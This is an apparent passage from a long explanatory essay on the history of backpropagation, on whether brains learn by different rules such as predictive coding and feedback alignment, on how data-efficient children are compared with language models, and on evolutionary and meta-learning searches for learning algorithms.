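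The dispute over credit now concerns other ideas. Schmidhuber published an essay in June 2026 tracing the current AI boom to his group's work in Munich in 1991. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier (2026) replied that the laboratories that turned such sketches into working systems also deserve credit.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the invention: the control-theory formulas, the general program, the application to neural networks, or the demonstration that it was useful. Whether the later discoverers knew of the earlier ones matters more for judging how hard the idea was to find. Rumelhart and Linnainmaa apparently didn't know of the earlier work. Werbos's case is less clear because he had studied control theory, and one of the sceptics on his committee was Larry Ho, who wrote a textbook on the subject with Bryson.

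### Memory networks and other ways to train hidden units

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged one. Suppose it has three units, each either +1 or −1, and stores the pattern +1, +1, −1. The weight between two units is the product of their values, so it is +1 between the first and second units and −1 for the other two pairs. If the second unit starts at −1 instead, its input from the others is (+1 × +1) + (−1 × −1) = 2. Because this is positive, the unit switches to +1, which restores the pattern.

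According to Schmidhuber, Shun-Ichi Amari had published the same kind of network in 1972, and Hopfield's paper added an analysis of how much it could store. Several others, including Kaoru Nakano and Teuvo Kohonen, published related work at about the same time as Amari. The network combines a model of magnets from the 1920s with a learning rule much like Hebb's from 1949, so its ingredients were widely available. This makes repeated discovery less surprising, whether or not Hopfield had read Amari.

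People also found different ways to train hidden units. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, built networks one layer at a time. They fitted each new layer to the data, then removed units that didn't help on separate test examples. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. In 1967 Amari proposed training all the layers together by gradient descent, and one of his students got this to work with two adjustable layers. The Boltzmann machine, Hinton's rival to backpropagation, had to estimate small differences between noisy measurements. Terrence Sejnowski, who helped invent it, found backpropagation about ten times faster.

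These alternatives are further evidence that AI did not depend on one lucky idea. Without backpropagation, engineers would have started from worse methods, and the field would probably have moved more slowly.

### What repeated discovery can tell us

We only know about the algorithms that somebody found, so a single discovery is weak evidence of how hard the search was. Further independent discoveries are stronger evidence, just as a second origin of neurons would be. If conditions between 1960 and 1987 would have produced an average of five independent discoveries of backpropagation, the chance of four or more, given at least one, is about 74%. If the average would have been only 0.1, the chance is about one in 25,000. Four is a cautious count because it includes only control theory, Linnainmaa, Werbos and Rumelhart.

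The discoveries were less independent than the calculation assumes, because the discoverers all knew calculus, had computers or expected to use them, and worked on problems in which many small quantities affect one result. Gradient descent dates from 1847, yet nobody seems to have found backpropagation in the following century, probably because the calculations were too long to do by hand. The repeated discoveries therefore show that the idea was easy for a mid-twentieth-century engineer to find. They are much weaker evidence of how hard it would have been to find without calculus and computers, just as the many origins of eyes can't show how hard it was for opsins to evolve.

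The evidence that engineers found the same learning rules independently is in some ways better than the evidence for convergent evolution. Biologists have to infer from living animals whether comb jellies evolved neurons separately, while historians can read the papers and interview the discoverers. However, ideas also spread through lectures and conversation, which leave no citations, whereas animal lineages as distant as ours and the octopus's can't borrow from each other. Independent discoveries also become rarer once the first is widely known, much as the first animals with nerves could have prevented other lineages from evolving them. People kept rediscovering backpropagation for a long time because its early discoverers were so obscure.

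The bigger problem is that we are looking at backpropagation because it succeeded. A learning rule that brains use and nobody has thought of would not appear in any history. Backpropagation is also the natural answer to a clear mathematical question, so anyone who needs to know how thousands of quantities affect one result is likely to arrive at it. If brains rely on a rule that answers a question engineers haven't asked, the ease of finding backpropagation is weak evidence that engineers would find that rule easily.

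There is also some evidence that backpropagation was not so easy to find. Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first learning networks, tried to send errors back to a hidden layer in 1962 but had only rough rules for doing it. Widrow and Hoff spent years trying to train two layers, and Widrow later said they would have given their "eye teeth" for backpropagation. All three used units that switch abruptly between two values. The output curve of such a unit is flat everywhere except at the threshold, so the slope in step 4 would be 0 and w would not change unless the total fell exactly on the threshold.

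They used these units partly because a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described neurons as all-or-nothing devices. When Werbos pointed out to Minsky that real neurons fire in volleys whose strength varies smoothly, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron produced ones and zeros. Liu thinks the most likely reason the pioneers missed backpropagation is bad luck, and the second most likely is this picture of the neuron. If the second explanation is right, imitating the brain's hardware delayed the discovery of a good learning algorithm.

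### Why success took decades

Neural networks trained by backpropagation did not clearly outperform other methods in computer vision until about 2011. In the 1990s, support vector machines were better at reading handwritten digits, and most machine learning researchers lost interest in backpropagation, Hinton recalled in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). Someone could reasonably have concluded then that the approach lacked something essential.

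Engineers lacked computing power more than anything else. By Schmidhuber's estimates, computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, and in 1991 computers were still about a million times slower per dollar than in 2022. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's group set a record on a standard test of handwritten digits using plain backpropagation on graphics chips, which do many calculations at once. A year later they sped up the training of deep convolutional networks by a factor of 60. According to Schmidhuber (2021), one of these networks misread 0.56% of the traffic signs in a 2011 contest, compared with 1.16% for people.

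Data was the second. A network with millions of weights can memorise a small set of examples without learning anything general. ImageNet, the photo collection that made deep learning famous in 2012, provided more than a million labelled pictures for training. Nobody could have assembled such a collection cheaply before the internet.

Deep networks also had a technical fault. The S-shaped curve is never steeper than 0.25, so if the weights are around 1, the error signal shrinks at least fourfold at each layer. After ten layers it is about a million times weaker, and the early layers hardly learn. Engineers now choose starting weights so that signals don't shrink or grow too much. They also use curves with a slope of 1 for positive totals, which Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in 1969. In 2015, connections that skip layers made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers.

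It is debatable how much these improvements count as missing algorithms. Schmidhuber says the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 did not really need its newer techniques and that the important thing was speed. He has an interest in saying so, because his group had already won contests with a similar network. Very deep networks evidently did need design changes, but these were small, some were decades old, and none replaced backpropagation as the learning rule.

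For about 25 years after 1986, poor results were weak evidence that engineers lacked the right learning rule. They had it, but couldn't yet run it on a large enough scale to see how good it was. This fits Moravec's expectation in the 1970s that computing power would make up for a good deal of missing finesse. But more computing power doesn't rescue every algorithm. Boltzmann machines benefited from the same faster chips and never caught up. Some of AI's present weaknesses may also need more than a larger computer. A network that forgets old skills when it learns new ones, for example, may need a different way of learning.

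## Whether the brain learns by something better than backpropagation

Soon after backpropagation became popular in 1986, some scientists objected that brains could not use it. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". Computers can run backpropagation even if brains cannot. But engineers would have a problem if brains use a different rule that learns more from the same experience, because evolution would then have found something that AI still lacks.

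### Why brains probably don't run textbook backpropagation

If a hidden unit connects to the output through a weight v, backpropagation calculates how much the unit contributed to the error by multiplying the error at the output by v. In a brain, v would be the strength of a synapse that carries signals only forwards. Another fibre would have to carry the error back through a synapse of the same strength, and that strength would have to change whenever v did. It is hard to see how a brain could keep trillions of such pairs matched.

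Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, count this as one of two serious objections. The other is that the error must reach the hidden neuron through a separate channel that doesn't alter the neuron's activity, because the change to v depends on the original activity. But the feedback that biologists know about changes how neurons fire.

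Backpropagation's timing would also be awkward for a brain. The network computes an answer, holds all its activities in memory while the errors travel back, and only then goes on to the next example. A gull diving for a fish has to keep seeing while its brain works out what went wrong a moment ago. Bartunov and colleagues knew of no evidence that clearly supports such separate phases in the brain.

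Some objections are less serious. A neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes, for example, but it could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, as dopamine neurons seem to. Together the objections make it very unlikely that the brain uses textbook backpropagation, but they don't rule out an approximation of it.

### What each synapse would have to know

Feedback alignment replaces the matching feedback synapses with fixed random ones. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) found that this works as long as the random signals point, on average, less than 90 degrees from those backpropagation would send. Half of them may point the wrong way at first, but the forward weights then change to suit the feedback.

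Suppose the input is 1, the correct output is 1, and the hidden unit passes on its total unchanged. The weight into the hidden unit, w, and the weight out of it, v, both start at 0, and the random feedback weight is −1. The output is 0, so the error (output minus correct output) is −1, which the feedback weight turns into +1 at the hidden unit. With a learning rate of 0.1, w falls to −0.1. On the next trial, the hidden unit's activity is −0.1, and the delta rule changes v by −0.1 × (−1) × (−0.1) = −0.01. Both weights are now negative, so their product is positive and the output starts to rise towards 1. The only signals used to change w were the input and the error fed back to the hidden unit.

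Predictive coding gives each neuron its own error, the difference between its activity and the activity the previous layer predicts for it. When the correct output arrives, activities throughout the network shift until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. The synapses change only after that, each in proportion to the sending neuron's activity times the receiving neuron's error. Both numbers are available at the synapse if a neighbouring neuron or a compartment of the cell holds the error.

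Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, call this order of events prospective configuration. They illustrate it with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose a single hidden neuron links the sight to both expectations, all three weights are 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. One round of learning then gives these results:

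| | Backpropagation | Prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron's activity during learning | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| New weight from river to hidden neuron | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| New weight from hidden neuron to sound | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| New weight from hidden neuron to smell | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Sound expected next time | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Smell expected next time | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Backpropagation weakens the first weight because it contributed to the wrong sound, although the correct smell depends on it too. The expected smell therefore falls about half as much as the expected sound. With prospective configuration, the hidden neuron first becomes less active, which makes the expected smell too weak. The rule corrects this new error by strengthening the smell connection, so the expected smell falls only about a sixth as much as the expected sound.

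Equilibrium propagation compares two states of a network. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, explain that the network first settles with only the input, and then settles again while something nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer. In the simplest networks, the change to a connection is proportional to

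(product of the two neurons' activities with the nudge − product without it) / strength of the nudge

If the two neurons' activities are 0.50 and 0.80 at first, and 0.52 and 0.81 with a nudge of 0.1, the change in their product divided by the nudge is (0.4212 − 0.4000)/0.1, or about 0.21. The synapse needs only the activities of its own two neurons, but it must store the first product until the second is available. As the nudge gets smaller, the changes in synaptic strength approach those of gradient descent.

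None of these rules meets every objection. Feedback alignment still needs a separate channel for errors. Predictive coding needs matching forward and backward weights, although Song and colleagues point out that weights that start equal will stay equal, because both synapses change by the same amount. If the weights start unequal, gradual decay could remove the difference. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* addresses the timing objection with a model of the cortex that learns all the time, without separate phases.

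### From failure on ImageNet to near parity

A rule that suits the brain's anatomy could still be too weak to explain what brains learn. Bartunov and colleagues therefore tested feedback alignment and target propagation on the ImageNet photographs. Target propagation runs the correct answer backwards through a learned, approximate inverse of the network to give each layer a target activity. Each network had five guesses at which of 1,000 kinds of object a picture showed.

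| Method | Pictures where all five guesses were wrong |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, with weights shared across the picture | 40% |
| Backpropagation, without shared weights | 49% |
| Feedback alignment | 83% |
| Target propagation, best version | 95% |
| Guessing at random | 99.5% |

The second row is the fair comparison for the two brain-inspired methods, because they didn't share weights either. (Real neurons have no known way to copy each other's synapses.) Some versions of these methods had nearly matched backpropagation on handwritten digits and small pictures, so success on easy tasks had been a poor guide to performance on harder ones. Bartunov and colleagues thought it was too early to give up on the methods, since engineers had spent years tuning networks for backpropagation and almost no time tuning them for anything else.

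Alternatives to backpropagation have commonly had trouble with deep networks. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* notes that feedback alignment works well in shallow networks but worse in deeper ones. Predictive coding had the same problem until recently. Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, combined several fixes and matched backpropagation in a ten-layer network. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained networks of up to 128 layers, though only on simple tasks.

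In June 2026, Kerjan and colleagues reported the first predictive coding network trained on full-size ImageNet. Its five guesses were all wrong for 13.2% of pictures, compared with 12.2% for the same ten-layer network trained by backpropagation and 15.3% for the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

This is a big improvement on 2018, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Kerjan and colleagues let their network share weights across the picture, which Bartunov's team had ruled out as unbiological, and their network sends errors back through the same weights that carry signals forwards. Their best version also compares a nudge towards the correct answer with a nudge away from it. A version that needs only one nudged state got 14.0%. In tests on a smaller network, nudges as small as 0.0002 were enough, but real neurons are noisy and would probably lose such a faint signal.

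Theory predicts this near match, because equilibrium propagation with small nudges approximates the changes that backpropagation makes. The result shows that a rule using mostly local information can do almost as well as backpropagation on a fairly hard task, but it gives no reason to think that such a rule could do better. No one has shown that these methods work for the systems that matter most now. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes large datasets such as ImageNet as the main challenge for local learning rules, "let alone large language models trained on trillions of tokens".

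### Evidence that another rule learns faster

Song and colleagues claim that prospective configuration beats backpropagation, at least in conditions like those that animals face. An animal has to learn from each event as it happens, while engineers usually average the changes from many examples before adjusting any weights. When networks updated after every example, they made fewer errors with prospective configuration than with backpropagation. Prospective configuration also did better with limited data, when the meanings of the outputs kept changing, and on three standard reinforcement learning problems. When networks were trained alternately on two sets of five kinds of clothing, those using prospective configuration forgot less of one set while learning the other.

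The comparisons were reasonably fair, because the team chose the best learning rate for each method separately. But the tasks were small. The hardest image test used CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object in tiny pictures, and Bartunov's results show that success on such tests can be a poor guide to larger problems. Similarly, Kerjan and colleagues found that partly fixing the output at the correct answer, which is closer to the usual way of training predictive coding networks, did as well as nudging on CIFAR-100 but much worse than the best form of nudging on a small-picture version of ImageNet. Prospective configuration fixes the output completely, so this wasn't a direct test of it, but its advantages may not survive in large networks.

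Behaviour provides a different kind of evidence. In one experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way if the background was blue and the other way if it was red. Later, feeling the "blue" force against a red background changed how they moved the next time the background was blue. A simple network trained by backpropagation learned nothing about blue from that trial, because its blue input was off. With prospective configuration, the force reactivated the hidden neuron for blue, so the network did learn about blue.

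People evidently use feedback to work out which situation they are in before they learn from it. Prospective configuration is one explanation, but a network with internal memory could learn by backpropagation to infer the situation from recent events, and might then behave the same way.

If the advantages are real, engineers can use them too, because Song and colleagues have published the rule and it runs on ordinary computers. Its main drawback is the extra computation needed to let the neurons' activities settle before each change to the weights. The team hopes that analogue hardware, in which physical quantities such as voltages would settle instead, will eventually make the rule faster than backpropagation.

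### Whether evolution or engineers have the better algorithm

In 2020 Lillicrap, Hinton and others argued that brains probably approximate gradients. They proposed that feedback changes neurons' activity, and that the differences in activity stand in for the errors that backpropagation would send. Yuan (2020), in *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*, quotes their argument that following gradients works so well in deep networks that evolution would have favoured brains that came as close to it as possible. This is plausible, but if evolution could also have reached a rule that learns faster, the same argument suggests that it would have favoured that rule.

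Hinton's view later shifted further in favour of backpropagation. In 2022, according to an article reposted on downes.ca, he still wanted researchers to look for more efficient alternatives inspired by the brain. By May 2023 he thought that AI might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do, as Hamilton (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. He reasoned that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, even though by his estimate language models had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain.

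The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the model and the child face different problems. A model with a trillion weights that reads 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) has 15 tokens for every weight, so it has to pack a lot of experience into little storage. A child who hears 100 million words has a million synapses for every word, and has to learn enough from relatively few words. An algorithm could be excellent at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

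In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) gives another reason why models contain so much knowledge. Thousands of identical copies of a model can each train on different data and average the changes to their weights. People can't do this, because the weights from one brain would be useless in another. This huge advantage for AI comes from digital hardware and would help almost any learning rule.

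Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks AI still lacks the important algorithm. He believes the cortex is a roughly uniform learning machine that starts out knowing very little. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* quotes his estimate that over 90% of the brain by volume exists only to run algorithms that learn from scratch. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira reports that Byrnes expects language models to level off and more brain-like AI to overtake them. That AI would use actor-critic learning, in which one part predicts reward and another uses the prediction errors to improve its actions. Engineers already have actor-critic learning, so in his view they mainly lack the cortex's learning algorithm.

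His best argument is that people with the same basic brain design went on to invent farming, science and computers, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Bartunov and colleagues agree that this points to a powerful, general learning algorithm. But it doesn't show that the algorithm differs much from the ones engineers use. People also had modern brains long before they had science, so these inventions depended partly on accumulated knowledge, and even the right algorithm might look unimpressive without it.

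Two of the best-known critics of language models have a different complaint. Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning with Barto, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that these models learn to imitate what people write, when they should learn from the results of their own actions. According to Alliancy, Yann LeCun still maintained in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen, and use those predictions to plan.

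These criticisms mostly concern what the models learn from and what they try to predict, so one could accept both and still use backpropagation. LeCun's own group trains its video models with it. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, which is closer to what Sutton wants, though this training usually ends before the public uses the model.

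### A child's hundred million words

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine in 2021 that brains "generalize and learn better and faster" than the best AI systems. Language seems to be the clearest example. By about age 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on about 36 trillion. At three-quarters of a word per token, those are roughly 110,000 and 270,000 times the child's total.

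Even a ratio that large isn't strong evidence that the brain has a better algorithm, because a language model and a child don't learn the same things. A language model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law, medicine and chemistry. Nobody knows how many words it would need to learn only what a 13-year-old knows.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest, comes closer to a fair test by limiting models to at most 100 million words of training text. In the first round, in 2023, the winning entries did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner combined two standard training methods, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. All these networks learned by backpropagation, so networks trained this way can evidently learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

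But a teenager can do much more with language than pass grammar tests. Many early entries also trained on the same text hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers limited entries to ten passes in 2025. In 2024, entries that used more computing tended to score higher, so some of the apparent gap in data may come from how much computing people are willing to use on each word.

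Children have other advantages besides their learning rule. They inherit some structure from their genes, and they see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about two million bytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, a little more than the text in a training set of 15 trillion tokens. But most of those bytes are repetitive, and blind children learn language about as well as sighted children. In the 2024 BabyLM contest, no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models. Sight may help a learner understand the world, but it probably doesn't explain why children learn language so quickly.

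Active exploration may matter more. A child who doesn't know what a ladle is can point at it and ask, and so gets the answer when it is useful, whereas a model in training mostly receives text in an order unrelated to what it has yet to learn. Size also helps. Larger artificial networks generally need fewer examples to reach the same performance, and by Hinton's figures, the brain has at least 100 times as many connections as a 2023 language model.

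Hinton also notes that a trained model can pick up something new from a few examples, and he likens this to a physicist who grasps a new result faster than a schoolchild would. On this view, training a model from random weights is more like evolution and childhood together than like childhood alone. That seems partly right, but people don't inherit English through evolution, and the model had to be trained on a vast amount of text before it could learn so quickly.

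Even after all these allowances, brains probably learn more from each experience. Nobody has worked out how much of this advantage comes from the rule that changes synapses. If the rule accounts for a factor of ten, better algorithms would let developers train on much less data. That would be useful but not necessary, because developers already have far more text than any child and can generate more practice problems by computer.

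### Skills without lasting learning

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must discover the rules by experimenting. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system at the time scored 0.5%. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the new model scored 62.7%. The foundation ran this test with its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every company's models.

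These games now give very little support to the claim that networks trained by gradient descent can't cope with anything really new, though one could have used them to argue for it earlier in 2026. But the score doesn't show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person, because it began with far more training than any human player. Most of the learning during a game also takes place in the model's working text, while its weights stay the same. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing that text. Much of the shortfall at 62.7% may therefore have come from lacking a good way to keep track of what the model had already found out.

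People can learn something new without losing what they already know. Microsoft's *Will machines ever be intelligent?* gives the example of someone who repairs a basement step that was always a few inches off. The person expects the old height at first, but adjusts without forgetting how to use other staircases.

A very small network shows why new training can damage an artificial network's older knowledge. Suppose the network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. It has learned weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Now it must also learn to output 1 when only the first input is 1. If it trains only on the new task, gradient descent raises the first weight to 1, which solves that task. But the network now outputs 1.5 when both inputs are 1. If the old and new examples had been mixed together, gradient descent would have found weights of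 1 and 0, which solve both tasks.

Prospective configuration wouldn't help here, because it differs from backpropagation only in networks with hidden units. The new examples contain no information about what the old task required. Song and colleagues accept that brains probably need other mechanisms to protect old memories, besides the rule that assigns credit. One candidate is replay, in which the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences during sleep and rest. Engineers use a similar method when they mix old examples into new training, but it takes more resources as the amount of old knowledge to protect grows.

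Deep networks trained on one task after another can also gradually lose their ability to learn. In 2024 Sutton and his colleagues at the University of Alberta reported that ordinary deep networks trained this way ended up doing no better than shallow ones. The team prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random weights. They called the method continual backpropagation, because the rest of the learning rule was still backpropagation.

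Lasting learning after deployment is the best remaining candidate for something that brains do and AI lacks. Honeybees and sea slugs can do it too, so whatever makes it possible may be very old. But the fixes that have worked so far, such as replay and fresh units, add to backpropagation and give no reason to think engineers need a completely different way of assigning credit. Developers also have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed, because they would have to retest the model every time it changed, and users could teach it harmful things. Some of the gap may reflect this choice, and outsiders can't easily tell how much would remain if developers seriously tried to close it.

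## Evolution as a search for learning algorithms

Evolution found the rules that govern how a honeybee's synapses change by trial and error. If engineers are missing a good learning rule, they could in principle search for it the same way. Such a search has a slow outer loop, in which natural selection changes genomes over many generations, and a fast inner loop, in which an animal built from each genome learns during its own life. What the animal learns is lost when it dies, unless others have copied it, and affects the future of its genes only through how many offspring it has.

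Engineers who can write a good learning algorithm (the inner loop) themselves don't need an evolutionary search (the outer loop) to find one. If they can't, the efficiency of that search and the cost of running it matter a great deal.

### How learning can make evolution easier

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Hinton and Nowlan simulated organisms with 20 possible neural connections, each controlled by one gene. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of connections was useful, and getting 19 of the 20 connections right was worth no more than getting none right. A thousand random genotypes per generation would include the right one about once in 1,000 generations, and even then mating would probably break it up.

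They then let some genes build switches that the organism sets by learning. On each learning trial, the organism tries a random combination of switch settings, and it keeps the useful pattern once it finds it. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes a population of 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each. At the start, half the genes build switches, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong.

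An organism with even one wrong gene cannot succeed. The chance of having none is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so only about three of the first thousand organisms could succeed. They typically have 13 switches to set, which gives each about one chance in nine of finding the pattern in its lifetime. Some have fewer switches and much better odds. The chance of at least one success in the first generation is about 40%, so the first success takes two or three generations instead of about 1,000.

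Organisms that find the right pattern sooner have more offspring. The search takes 1,024 trials on average with ten switches and 512 with nine, so each right gene that replaces a switch halves it. Learning therefore lets selection reward partial progress, which gave no advantage without learning. Houghton reports that the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations. A little under half the genes are still switches at that point, so the organisms still have about nine connections to learn. Hinton and Nowlan found little pressure to fix the last few, because going from two switches to one saves only two trials.

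Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, and it can occur without anything an organism learns entering its genes. A change that looks like a hard step because 20 things have to be right at once may therefore be fairly easy to evolve in animals that already learn. Houghton got a similar result from cooperation by letting a group of four succeed if at least one member had the right version of each gene.

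The effect can't explain where the first learning rule came from, though. Hinton and Nowlan also point out that an organism must be able to recognise success before learning can help it, and that the effect matters little if evolution could already reach the same result through gradual improvements. The effect also applies only to traits that experience can adjust, so an animal with five percent of an eye can't gain the rest by learning.

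### What fits in a genome

Even if selection can gradually replace learning with genes, animals aren't born knowing most of what they need. One reason is that the world changes. Another is that a genome is too small to describe a large brain, as Zador (2019) calculated in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds 6 billion bits, or somewhat less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each. To say which of 10¹¹ neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than 10¹¹. A full wiring list would therefore take

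10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out how strong each synapse is. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its wiring list needs about 63,000 bits, and its genome could hold thousands of copies of that list.

A mammal's genome must therefore contain rules for building a brain instead of a list of connections. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful, because rules that pass through it have to be general. The visual and auditory cortex, for example, have similar wiring. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* concludes that compressing a network into a much smaller description favours simple circuits that can be reused.

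Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders hunt as soon as they are born, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. On this view, animals learn quickly largely because their brains start out with the right structure, and engineers who look only for a better learning rule may be looking for the wrong thing.

The bottleneck may be looser than the arithmetic suggests. Much of the human genome probably does nothing, and one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large, so there was room for more innate knowledge. It may matter more that nothing carries what a brain learns back into its genes. Hinton and Nowlan note that writing a learned skill into the genes would mean working backwards through learning and development to find which genes to change, which is extremely hard to compute. AI developers, by contrast, can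 copy a trained network with everything it has learned.

Everything evolution discovered about learning fits in less than a gigabyte, which is encouraging for engineers, but a short rule can still be hard to find. Hinton and Nowlan's useful pattern takes only 20 bits to write down. If it took 100 bits and partial progress still brought no reward, a random search would need about 10³⁰ tries.

### Machines that search for learning rules

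The slow loop can also be ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used it to train a recurrent network, one whose activity carries over from each step to the next. Suppose the network plays many short games with two slot machines, one paying out 75% of the time and the other 25%. The better machine changes from game to game, so no fixed choice works well. Training slowly adjusts the weights until the network tries a machine, keeps track of the results in its activity and settles on the better one. It can still learn which machine is better in each new game after its weights are frozen.

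The rule it learned can also suit these games better than the rule that trained it. Since one machine is always good and the other bad, a loss on the left machine is evidence that the right machine is the good one. A rule that treated the machines separately would not use this evidence.

In 2018 the same group proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in much this way. According to Jensen, this explains why animals get faster at learning after many tasks with the same structure. Hattori and colleagues (2023) studied animals that had to keep track of which choice was rewarded. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, learning across sessions depended on changes to synapses, while learning within a session depended on ongoing activity. DeepMind's *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* suggests that learning on two timescales helps people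 grasp a new video game in minutes. If so, evolution didn't have to find the fast rule, only a slow rule and a brain that the slow rule could train.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) came closer to evolution. It represented a learning algorithm as a short program with separate parts for setting up memory, making predictions and learning from the correct answers. The population started with empty programs. In each cycle, the search typically picked ten programs at random, copied the best, changed the copy at random and removed the oldest program in the population. Useful programs were rare even for fitting a straight-line relationship, where only about one random program in ten million did better than a standard method.

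In one experiment, the programs had to imitate a small "teacher" network. When there was only one teacher, evolution produced a program with the teacher's weights built in as fixed numbers. When there were 100 teachers with different weights, no single set of fixed numbers could match them all, and evolution produced code for backpropagation. This illustrates when learning is worth evolving, but the researchers had limited the search to the operations such a network needs and fixed the length of each part of the program to match a known solution.

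A second experiment removed those limits and allowed a much longer list of mathematical operations, all typically learned by high school, with no derivatives. The best program told two kinds of object apart in small pictures with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent.

The researchers could count how many of these searches failed, whereas a selection effect hides any failures in the history of life. Of 20 searches, 13 beat the standard network on the tests used to choose between programs. In another test, all 30 searches with little training time evolved a learning rate that shrinks during training, a technique engineers already used. Only 3 of 30 did so with more training time. The results suggest that a blind search can find useful learning rules fairly reliably, at least on tiny problems and with the right building blocks.

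Oh et al. (2025) worked on a much larger scale. Their learning rule, DiscoRL, is itself a neural network, which takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. Many agents learn with the current rule, and the outer loop then adjusts the rule by gradient descent so that agents learn better. The agents also make some predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked on other kinds of game, and the method matched or beat the best human-designed rules on several benchmarks.

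*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic ideas such as temporal-difference learning. The 2025 rule is a partial answer, because some of its predictions are about things standard rules don't normally predict, such as how varied the agent's later choices will be and when large rewards will come. However, it is hard to say exactly what the rule does, because rules stored as network weights are opaque, as Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* points out. Google's researchers searched for rules written as formulas instead, and on simple tasks their search rediscovered temporal-difference learning.

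People supplied a good deal of the design in each case:

| Search | What people supplied | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The recurrent network, the slow learning rule, the rewards and sets of related tasks | Reinforcement learning |
| Real and colleagues, teacher networks | Only the necessary operations, the lengths of the program's parts, and data made by networks of the kind to be found | Evolution |
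| Real and colleagues, pictures | A longer list of basic operations, the three-part program, and labelled pictures shown one at a time | Evolution |
| Oh and colleagues | The agents' networks, the rewards, the games, and what the rule takes in and puts out | Gradient descent |

Human design weakens these results as evidence that evolution could easily have found learning rules from nothing. This matters less for engineers, who will always have human design available. But human design also limits what a search can find. The programs in Real and colleagues' search had no loops and processed one example at a time, so the search couldn't find some techniques that modern networks depend on. Similarly, a search for reinforcement-learning rules won't find a way of learning that doesn't use rewards.

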